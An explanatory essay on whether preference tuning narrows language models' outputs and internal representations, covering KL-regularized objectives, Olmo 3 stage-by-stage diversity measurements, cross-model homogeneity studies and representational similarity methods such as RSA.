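# Does preference tuning make the internal representations of language models converge?

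## Preference tuning, representations and four meanings of convergence

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of large language models. People, or other models, judge which of two answers is better, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better one. Chatbots owe much of their tone and helpfulness to it. Models that have gone through it, and through the other stages that follow pretraining, also give less varied answers than the models they started from, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

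The best-known illustration comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and saw the answers fall into two visible groups: time as a river and, less often, time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and corrected the picture. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and a weaver in only 13.6%, with a long tail of trains, glaciers and candles behind them. That is one favourite and many rarities, not two clusters. (They also found that the original prompt read "involving time", not "about time".)

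All of this concerns the text that models produce. Whether their activations also narrow is a separate question, and "convergence" or "collapse" of activations can mean at least four different things.

### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and checkpoints for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so the "before" model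 in a before-and-after comparison has already been trained on some material of the kind used later.

A base model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this. The developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. Tülu 3, another open recipe, used roughly 940,000 prompts for this step.

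Preference tuning comes next. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model writes pairs of answers and raters pick the better of each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that accounts for the picks. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The language model then trains to earn high scores without moving too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective. In shortened notation, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make $J$ as large as possible, where

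$$J(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer that the model in training writes to it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over both. The model in training has weights $\theta$ and gives that answer with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reward model is $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers from the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model.

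Rafailov and colleagues describe the penalty as a protection for diversity, among other things. How much it protects depends on $\beta$. The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the SFT model compares time to a river in 40% of its answers, and suppose every river metaphor scores 0.3 above every other metaphor. Under Bradley–Terry that is a faint preference: raters would choose the river in 57% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of a river by $e^{3}$, about 20, and the river's share rises to 93%. Abandoning every other metaphor altogether would incur a penalty of only 0.09, against a gain of 0.18 in average reward. A slight majority taste can become a near-monopoly with the penalty in place and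 working as intended.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation turns the solution above around and expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels in the difference. Let $\Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ stand for how far training has raised the log-probability of an answer above its reference value. What remains is an ordinary classification loss:

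$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l))\big)\right].$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now holds triples of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over these triples. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, most strongly for pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order. Both this loss and the RLHF objective constrain the probabilities of whole answers, but neither contains an activation, so they leave open how the network computes those probabilities.

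Many recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tülu 3*. RLVR replaces the reward model with a check of the answer, for instance against a known mathematical result, and rewards the model only when the answer passes. This is not preference tuning, and some outputs, such as a metaphor about time, cannot be verified this way. In practice, both labels are used more loosely. Olmo 3's RLVR stage also covers general chat and, as Karouzos and colleagues note, drops the KL penalty. Olmo 3's preference pairs come partly from judgements by a GPT model instead of human raters.

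The order of stages varies too. Olmo 3 has a "Think" line and an "Instruct" line, each with SFT, DPO and RLVR, and the Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. An "RL-Zero" line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which gives researchers a tuned model without preference tuning. Lambert describes commercial models by 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, and some recent recipes train several specialist models and distil them into one. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are therefore more useful than stronger models for isolating the effect of preference tuning, because both provide checkpoints from before and after DPO.

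### Representations and the activation matrix

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector with information from earlier tokens. The vector at one layer and one token position is a representation. A ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 320 of them, so anyone who measures "the representation of a prompt" has to choose which of them to use.

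*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token's vector at the last layer as the representation. That vector depends on the whole preceding text and directly determines the probabilities of the next token. A middle layer or an average over positions is also a legitimate choice, and can give different results.

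Once the choice is made, the data form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row is one input, each column is one unit of the network, and $X_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $j$ on input $i$. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), uses this format throughout. One row might come from "Write a metaphor about time", the next from "Write a metaphor about hope". Running a second model on the same prompts in the same order gives a second matrix, and corresponding rows of the two matrices come from the same prompt.

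### Four quantities

| Quantity | Held fixed | Varies | What a change means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift from the base model | Inputs, layer, token position | Checkpoint: before or after tuning | More drift: training moved the activations, in whatever direction |
| Across-prompt spread | Model, layer, token position | Prompt | Less spread: different prompts occupy fewer directions |
| Within-prompt spread | Model, prompt, layer | Sampled answer | Less spread: repeated answers pass through more similar internal states |
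| Cross-model similarity | Inputs | Model | More similarity: two models arrange the same inputs more alike |

Drift is the easiest to compute. The tuned network starts as a copy of the earlier one, so column 17 before tuning corresponds to column 17 after it, and the matrices can be subtracted directly. But drift alone does not show whether the representations have narrowed. If tuning adds the same vector to every row of $X$, every representation moves, but the distances between them do not change. Drift measured from the base model to the DPO checkpoint also includes the effects of SFT, while drift measured from the SFT checkpoint does not.

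Across-prompt spread measures how many directions a single model's representations vary in across many prompts, such as requests for metaphors about time, hope, silence, travel and food. It could stay high even if the model's answers to each prompt became monotonous. For example, a model that always compares time to a river and hope to a window may still represent the two prompts as far apart as before.

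Within-prompt spread looks closest to what worries people about the time metaphors, but a fall in spread across a model's own answers can simply reflect the narrowing of the text, without adding any evidence about the model's internals. With the weights and the prompt fixed, the representation at the last token of the prompt is the same on every run. Differences appear only after the model has sampled different words and read them back in. If 50 answers all say "time is a river" in the same words, their activations are identical because the same weights processed the same text.

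"Spread" is also ambiguous, since it can mean how far apart points lie or how many directions they vary in. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the two can differ in numerical embeddings of models' answers. These embeddings came from a separate embedding model, not from the activations of the models that wrote the answers. Of the twelve topics, time had the most tightly clustered answers within a model, but it ranked among the most diverse by two counts of directions, because the small differences among answers around the river image ran in many directions.

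Cross-model similarity measures how alike two models are. Its level after tuning is not very informative, since two models tuned from the same base were identical when tuning began. It is more informative to measure whether the tuned versions of models A and B are more alike than their base versions were. This change can also differ from changes in the other quantities. For example, if A settled on rivers and B on weavers, within-prompt spread would fall in both models even if they became no more alike. Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction for text, between repetition within one model and homogeneity between models.

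### Matching inputs instead of units

Comparisons between models also face a problem that neuroscientists met first. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which gave one of the main tools its name, explains that testing a computational model against brain recordings requires knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which recording channel, and usually nobody knows. The same problem arises between two brains. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) points out that people carry the same information in fine-scale patterns of cortical activity that differ from one person to the next, so aligning the anatomy does not align the patterns.

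Separately trained networks are in the same position. Nothing connects unit 17 of one to unit 17 of the other, and they may not even have the same number of units. But they can be given the same stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat each stimulus as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. They compare brains, or brains and models, through the distances between points, which doesn't require pairing neurons. For example, they can check whether two pictures that lie close together in one system also lie close together in the other.

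The dot products of all pairs of rows in $X$ form the table $XX^{\top}$, which has $n$ rows and $n$ columns regardless of the number of units. Reordering the units or rotating the whole space replaces $X$ with $XQ$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix ($QQ^{\top}=I$). This leaves the table unchanged, because $(XQ)(XQ)^{\top} = XQQ^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. Representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment compare tables of this general kind. Hyperalignment instead fits a rotation for each system that brings matching rows together. Haxby and colleagues note that it works on data from artificial networks as well as brains. All three methods depend on the choice of stimuli, and models will look alike if the prompts are ones on which they all behave the same way.

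### How text can narrow while activations barely move

Klabunde and colleagues warn that seemingly similar representations can produce different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from different representations. The last step of a language model's computation shows why. Let $h$ be the final vector that enters the output layer. The model has an output vector $w_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary. It computes a score $z_v = w_v\cdot h$ for each token and converts the scores to probabilities with $p_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Because of the exponential, adding $c$ to a token's score multiplies its odds by $e^c$.

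Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and gives "river" a probability of 40%. Let $h$ have length 100, and let $w_{\text{river}}$ have length 1 and, for simplicity, be orthogonal to the other output vectors. Adding $3w_{\text{river}}$ to $h$ raises the score of "river" by 3, which increases its odds twentyfold and its probability to 93%, the same jump as in the reward example above. The vector $h$ has moved by only 3% of its length, and the cosine between its old and new positions is still above 0.999. Sampling can remove the remaining variation. Jiang and colleagues used a common rule that keeps only the most probable tokens until they jointly reach 90%. At 93%, "river" reaches that threshold alone, so the model writes it every time.

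The numbers are invented, and real output vectors are not orthogonal, but the mechanism is general. Tuning may also change the output vectors, which can alter the next-word prediction without moving $h$. Conversely, $h$ could move far along directions nearly orthogonal to the output vectors, which would register as drift but barely change the next-word prediction.

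## How much the outputs narrow, and at which stage

A measure of internal collapse is only useful if it can be compared with changes in the model's outputs. The outputs narrow a great deal, but much of the narrowing happens during SFT, and how much preference tuning adds depends on the model family and the task. The theory of narrowing, however, is clearest for preference tuning.

### Why the objective favours a few answers

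Take the RLHF objective for a single prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Reward minus penalty is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ lets the two sums merge:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

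Here $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ is the solution quoted earlier, and $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers. The first term, $\beta\log Z$, does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Maximizing reward under this penalty therefore amounts to matching a fixed target distribution, which may itself be narrow.

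Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and $\beta=0.2$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 148.4 | 74.2 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 3.7 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.003 |

Two independent samples agree 38% of the time before tuning and 91% at the optimum, where B, a decent answer with half the top reward, has almost disappeared.

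GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their argument on the ratio between two answers at the optimum, where $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 with $\beta=0.001$, which they call a commonly used value, makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as likely. If two answers earn the same reward, the second term vanishes and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. This is the usual situation with verifiable rewards, so a correct answer that starts out rare relative to another correct answer stays that way. If A and B both earn a reward of 1 in the example, the optimal probabilities become 0.62 for A, 0.37 for B and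 0.002 for the wrong answer, and A and B keep their 5-to-3 ratio.

When a rarer answer has a higher reward than a common one, the optimum favours one or the other depending on $\beta$. In one of the paper's simulations, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one 1.0. According to the formula, the optimum there switches from the rarer answer to the common one as $\beta$ rises above about 0.132.

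Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents collapse, mostly because they mean different things by "collapse". Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that maximizing reward with no penalty turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer keeps a nonzero probability with the penalty, and counts this as avoiding collapse. Answer C keeps a probability of about one in 390, but someone who draws 50 samples has an 88% chance of never seeing it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful explanation, which is that maximizing expected reward pushes the model toward collapse and the KL term only counteracts that pressure.

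The target is a design choice, and GX-Chen and colleagues change it with a small correction to the reward. They set a reward threshold for good answers, use the good answer most likely under the reference model as an anchor, and raise the reward of the rarer good answers just enough to offset their lower probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the correction raises B's reward from 0.5 to 1.10, and the optimal probabilities become roughly 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.001 for C. They report that this change improves quality and diversity in both language models and models that generate molecules.

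All of this describes the optimum, which real training may never reach. It also does not apply to SFT, which uses no reward and instead copies the distribution of its example answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when each prompt has one target answer, the best solution on the training prompts gives that answer probability one. How much SFT narrows a model's outputs therefore depends on how varied its example answers are.

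### Early measurements

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran one of the first controlled comparisons. They tuned models with SFT, with RLHF, and with best-of-N, in which a model writes several answers and a reward model selects one. They then tested how well each version handled inputs unlike its training data and how varied its outputs were. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, RLHF reduced diversity both among answers to the same input and across answers to different inputs. The second effect matters here because a model that gives similar answers to different prompts is more likely to have internal representations that vary less across prompts than a model that only gives similar answers to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues described the outcome as a tradeoff between generalization and diversity.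 A later workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, separated the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of whole outputs and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether a model can stand in for a population of people who think differently. Varied answers are not enough to show this, because a model that picks colours at random also gives varied answers, but every simulated person varies in the same way. So they compared the variation within one simulated person with the variation between people. In the first task, 150 simulated people each gave two colours for each of 199 words. The score for a word was the average gap between internal and population variability, divided by $\sqrt2$. Real people scored 15.8 on average.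 In the second task, simulated people judged which of two animals, or two US politicians, was more like a third. A clustering model then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each item. For real people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

One study tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and tried to simulate different people by raising the sampling temperature or putting personas in the prompt. No model was as diverse as humans, and the aligned model in a pair was generally less diverse than its counterpart. Comparing Tulu with Tulu-DPO comes close to isolating the effect of preference tuning, but three other pairs isolate it less well. The Llama pair compares the aligned model with the base model, so the difference also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. In one Mistral pair and the Gemma pair, different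 developers trained the two models.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed account of when outputs narrow. They used 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three from the Think line, three from the Instruct line, and six RL-Zero models. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from summarization and code to creative writing and contested values. For the Think models, they scored only the final answers, not the written reasoning. Their main measure of semantic diversity was the mean cosine distance between sentence embeddings of the answers. The table gives each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

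| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

The two full pipelines, Think and Instruct, end with nearly the same output diversity but lose it at different stages. In Think, almost all of the loss happens at SFT. In Instruct, DPO accounts for a large share, removing 37% of the diversity left after SFT, compared with 11% in Think. Instruct's SFT figure reflects two rounds of SFT, because the stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint. The first round reduced diversity by 62 points and the second restored 24 of them, so further training can evidently make a model's answers more diverse again.

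Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep Think drop to its data, about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two teacher models, whereas the Instruct data drew on several sources. They suggest that DPO then had little left to remove in Think because both the preferred and rejected answers were already close to what the model tended to produce. The similar end points fit that explanation. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet varied the number of teachers alone, so these two training runs make the teachers' role plausible but don't establish it.

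RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity. This is surprising because it was trained without a KL penalty, and the theory, taken literally, predicts the most narrowing in that case. This could be because training stopped well short of the optimum, or because many different answers could earn the rewards. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, while those rewarded for code that runs kept 88%. The diversity came with lower quality. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RL-Zero models answered 50–61% correctly, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%. Their stories beat the base model's in about half of comparisons, while stories from Think and Instruct did so in more than 97%.

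The outputs narrow mainly in meaning. The Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively distinct answers a set contains, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 out of a possible 16. Vocabulary often became more varied. On creative writing, Think's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the semantic distance between its answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Logical diversity, measured by whether a classifier judged answers to contradict one another, held up better than one would expect from either final Vendi score. Think's answers on contested values still contradicted each other on balance, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether that reflected several viewpoints or incoherence.

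The visible reasoning does not cause the narrowing either. Suppressing it in the Think models lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points, but answers became no more varied on almost every task. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety is in the weights, though this does not necessarily mean that the activations occupy fewer directions.

The temperature setting probably makes the losses look smaller than they are. Every model ran at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. A lower temperature makes sampling less varied, so the base model would presumably have scored higher at 1.0.

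These profiles are more useful than the overall drop for anyone measuring activations. If a measure of internal spread tracks the diversity of the text, it should fall mostly at SFT in Think, fall at both SFT and DPO in Instruct, and barely change in RL-Zero. A measure that falls equally in all three reflects something other than text diversity.

### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones?

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, since there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed semantic diversity both over all 16 answers and over only the correct ones. Any loss of diversity that remains among the correct answers is genuine narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

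| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable format rules (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The low figures for code depend on the measure. Sentence embeddings are a crude way to compare programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the syntax trees of correct programs instead, Think's solutions on HumanEval looked structurally similar. Filtering also requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, so the filtered average excludes problems that a model nearly always fails.

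The loss of diversity among correct answers reduces the benefit of majority voting, where a system samples 16 answers and returns the most common. Voting raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think was already at 93%, so it had less to gain, but on an algebra set where two models both scored about 49%, the one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting and the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

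If a model's internal representations become less spread out on mathematics or code prompts, this may be partly because the model has improved and gives fewer wrong answers. Open-ended prompts partly avoid this problem because they have no wrong answers to remove, but a base model's incoherent answers still count as variety.

### What the base model already prefers

Most of the comparisons so far treat the base model as the diverse starting point. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the base model's preferences already contain the later convergence, and that SFT mainly brings it out.

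They first followed Tülu 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion) through SFT, DPO and RLVR, sampling 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. After SFT, most prompts already had a mean similarity between answers above 0.7, and later stages raised it only modestly. The ranking of prompts by similarity also changed little from one stage to the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. The small increase after SFT seems at odds with the 23-point drop during DPO in Olmo's Instruct line, but that drop was largest in summarization and code reasoning, which the 100 prompts hardly test, and the sampling temperatures also differed.

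This comparison does not include a base model, so it cannot show whether SFT created the convergence or revealed it. To test this, Fortier and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general instruction examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors covered the five topics of interest or used the comparisons that the model later settled on. The tuned model still developed favourites, and its favourite for time was the river.

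Next they tried to plant a particular metaphor by adding one example of it per topic:

- When the example used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison took 48–92% of later answers.
- When it used the sixth most common comparison, its share was only 1–12%.
- When it used an implausible food comparison, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not pick it up, and 48% of its time metaphors were still rivers.

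SFT could teach the sandwich, but it took five to seven repetitions. The paper's phrase "amplified, but not introduced" therefore holds for a single example, but not for SFT in general. A production dataset has millions of examples and may repeat a style thousands of times. Olmo's Instruct line partly recovered its diversity, which also shows that SFT data can change a model's answers substantially.

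In prompting experiments, about eight tokens of context were enough to make a varied base model's answers converge like a chatbot's, with no change to its weights. Given "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the Llama base model produced a wide assortment of metaphors. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before the same words, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With that opening, the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of answers respectively.

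Prompt format complicates any comparison of activations before and after tuning. If the base model reads a bare prompt and the tuned model reads the same prompt in a chat format, the difference in activations may come from the format instead of the training. The diversity of the base model's outputs also depends on the text that precedes the question.

### Are models growing more like one another?

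The evidence that models resemble one another is weaker than the evidence that each repeats itself. Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* argues, mainly from embedding similarity, that models also converge on each other. Even with a sampler meant to encourage variety, 81% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% above 0.8. The paper compared these with pairs of answers to different prompts, which typically score 0.1 to 0.2.

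Schaeffer and colleagues object that almost any two sensible answers to the same question would score above that baseline, because they share a topic, a language and a format. They used Jiang and colleagues' data to build a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% exceed 0.8, depending on how one sorts answers into ideas. The original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. There is still no set of human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know whether the models' preference for an idea like the river is a failure or an accurate reflection of how people write.

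Fortier and colleagues used the same embedding model to compare stages, so the same floor applies, and two different ideas would produce a similarity just above 0.7. Their counts of how often rivers and thieves appear are stronger evidence because they do not depend on embeddings.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number would be 1 if each model's answers formed a separate cluster, and about 22 if the answers did not depend on which model wrote them. Eight is closer to the number for separate clusters, and it is unclear what number 25 independent but competent writers would produce.

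In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) replaced a single score with 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, structure and style. In their human study, whole-answer embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with readers' judgements of shared meaning, while matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.61. They then compared 18 models on 279 prompts. The models looked nearly interchangeable when compared by embeddings, but were easy to tell apart by word overlap, formatting, and stock openings and closings.

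To follow change over time, the researchers took one model a year from each of five families, from 2024 to 2026. Distances between outputs of the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of them. Distances between outputs of different models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. Models therefore became more self-consistent, but on most measures they did not become more alike. Embedding distance between models was an exception, falling by 10%, while sentence-level distance rose by almost as much. The models also changed in size and architecture over those years, so the trend can't be attributed to any particular training method.

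The embedding result has a further weakness, which follows from the geometry of cosine distance. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the mean embeddings of two models' answers to a prompt. Let $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ be the average cosine distances within each model and $D_{AB}$ the average between them. Then

$$D_{AB}=\tfrac12\left(D_{AA}+D_{BB}\right)+\tfrac12\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2 .$$

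The average distance between two models' outputs depends partly on how much each model's own outputs vary. If both models become more repetitive, this distance falls even if the gap between their mean embeddings, $\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert$, stays the same. For Qiu and colleagues' 18 models, the average distance was 0.176 between models and 0.101 within them, so more than half of the distance between models comes from variation within each model. An increase in repetitiveness could account for some or all of the 10% fall.

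The same caution applies to their most relevant finding for preference tuning, a comparison of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at matching stages. The embedding distance between the two models fell by about a third during preference tuning, from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. The models also became more similar in sentence-level matching and word overlap, but their formatting came to differ more, both in the use of headers and in how they open and close an answer. Part of the drop in embedding distance may reflect narrowing within each model. The Allen Institute for AI developed both pipelines, and models from unrelated developers may behave differently.

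*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that errors are more correlated among instruction-tuned models. Its measure discounts the agreement that high accuracy alone would produce. Shared errors are a better sign of similarity than shared correct answers, which any two good models will have. But instruction tuning includes SFT and whatever follows it, so the finding does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

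### A lost ability or a changed default

A tuned model that nearly always uses the metaphor "river" may have lost the other metaphors, or it may still produce them when a prompt calls for them. Its activations should differ between the two cases. Most of the evidence suggests that the model can still produce the other metaphors.

Simple rewording of the prompt clearly makes models choose the most common idea less often, but it may not bring back many new ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%. The estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled.

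Dierking and colleagues directly tested the distinction between what they call *default collapse*, the narrowing of answers to a neutral prompt, and *steerability*, a model's ability to adopt a stated perspective on request. Each of their questions describes an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models towards one end, then used questions outside the training set to check which option the models chose by default and whether they could follow an instruction to take either side.

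Default answers changed first. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability, the ability to take whichever side the prompt requests, declined more slowly under SFT, and it also declined under DPO and RLHF. For the same number of steps, it fell further with a weaker KL penalty, as the closed-form optimum would suggest. Eventually the models chose the trained side regardless of which side the prompt requested. Steerability lasted longer in free-form answers, where some checkpoints could still argue for the opposing view after they had stopped choosing it from a list.

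Refusal explained little of this. Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize which of the two answers expressed a given perspective, without asking them to adopt it. On most questions where steering failed, the models now got this wrong too, so the training had damaged more than the default choice. The damage was easy to reverse. They took Llama 3.1 checkpoints with recognition and steerability near zero and trained them briefly on the recognition questions alone. Both abilities rose above 90% on held-out questions, while the default choice from the earlier training largely remained.

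Such a quick recovery suggests that the network still had most of what it needed to tell the two perspectives apart but had stopped using it. But the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the gain may be transfer between two closely related tasks. The training was also deliberately one-sided, with a single value and a fixed answer to every question, which is harsher than the mix of goals in an ordinary preference dataset.

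## Comparing representations by pairwise similarity: RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) both measure how similarly two systems arrange the same prompts. This is different from how widely either system spreads the prompts out, though people often confuse the two.

### RSA

The method that *Representational similarity analysis* introduced has three steps:

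1. Present the same $n$ stimuli to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each system, compute the distance between every pair of patterns. The resulting table is a representational dissimilarity matrix. It is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal.
3. List the $n(n-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal of each table and correlate the two lists.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, used RSA to compare two species. They showed the same 92 images of objects to two monkeys and four people. They recorded 674 single neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, then scanned the same region in the people and selected 316 small volumes of tissue for analysis. The neurons could not be paired with the volumes, but each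 species yielded a table of 4,186 distances, one for each pair of images, and the two tables correlated at 0.49. A test against chance that shuffled the image labels 10,000 times gave $p<0.0001$.

A single coarse division could produce such a correlation, since both species separated animate from inanimate objects. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore also computed the correlation within each category. It was 0.51 among animate objects, 0.20 among inanimate ones, and indistinguishable from zero among the 12 human faces. Comparisons of language models need the same check. If half the prompts ask for code and half for conversation, two models can correlate highly because both separate code from conversation, even if they represent the prompts within each group differently.

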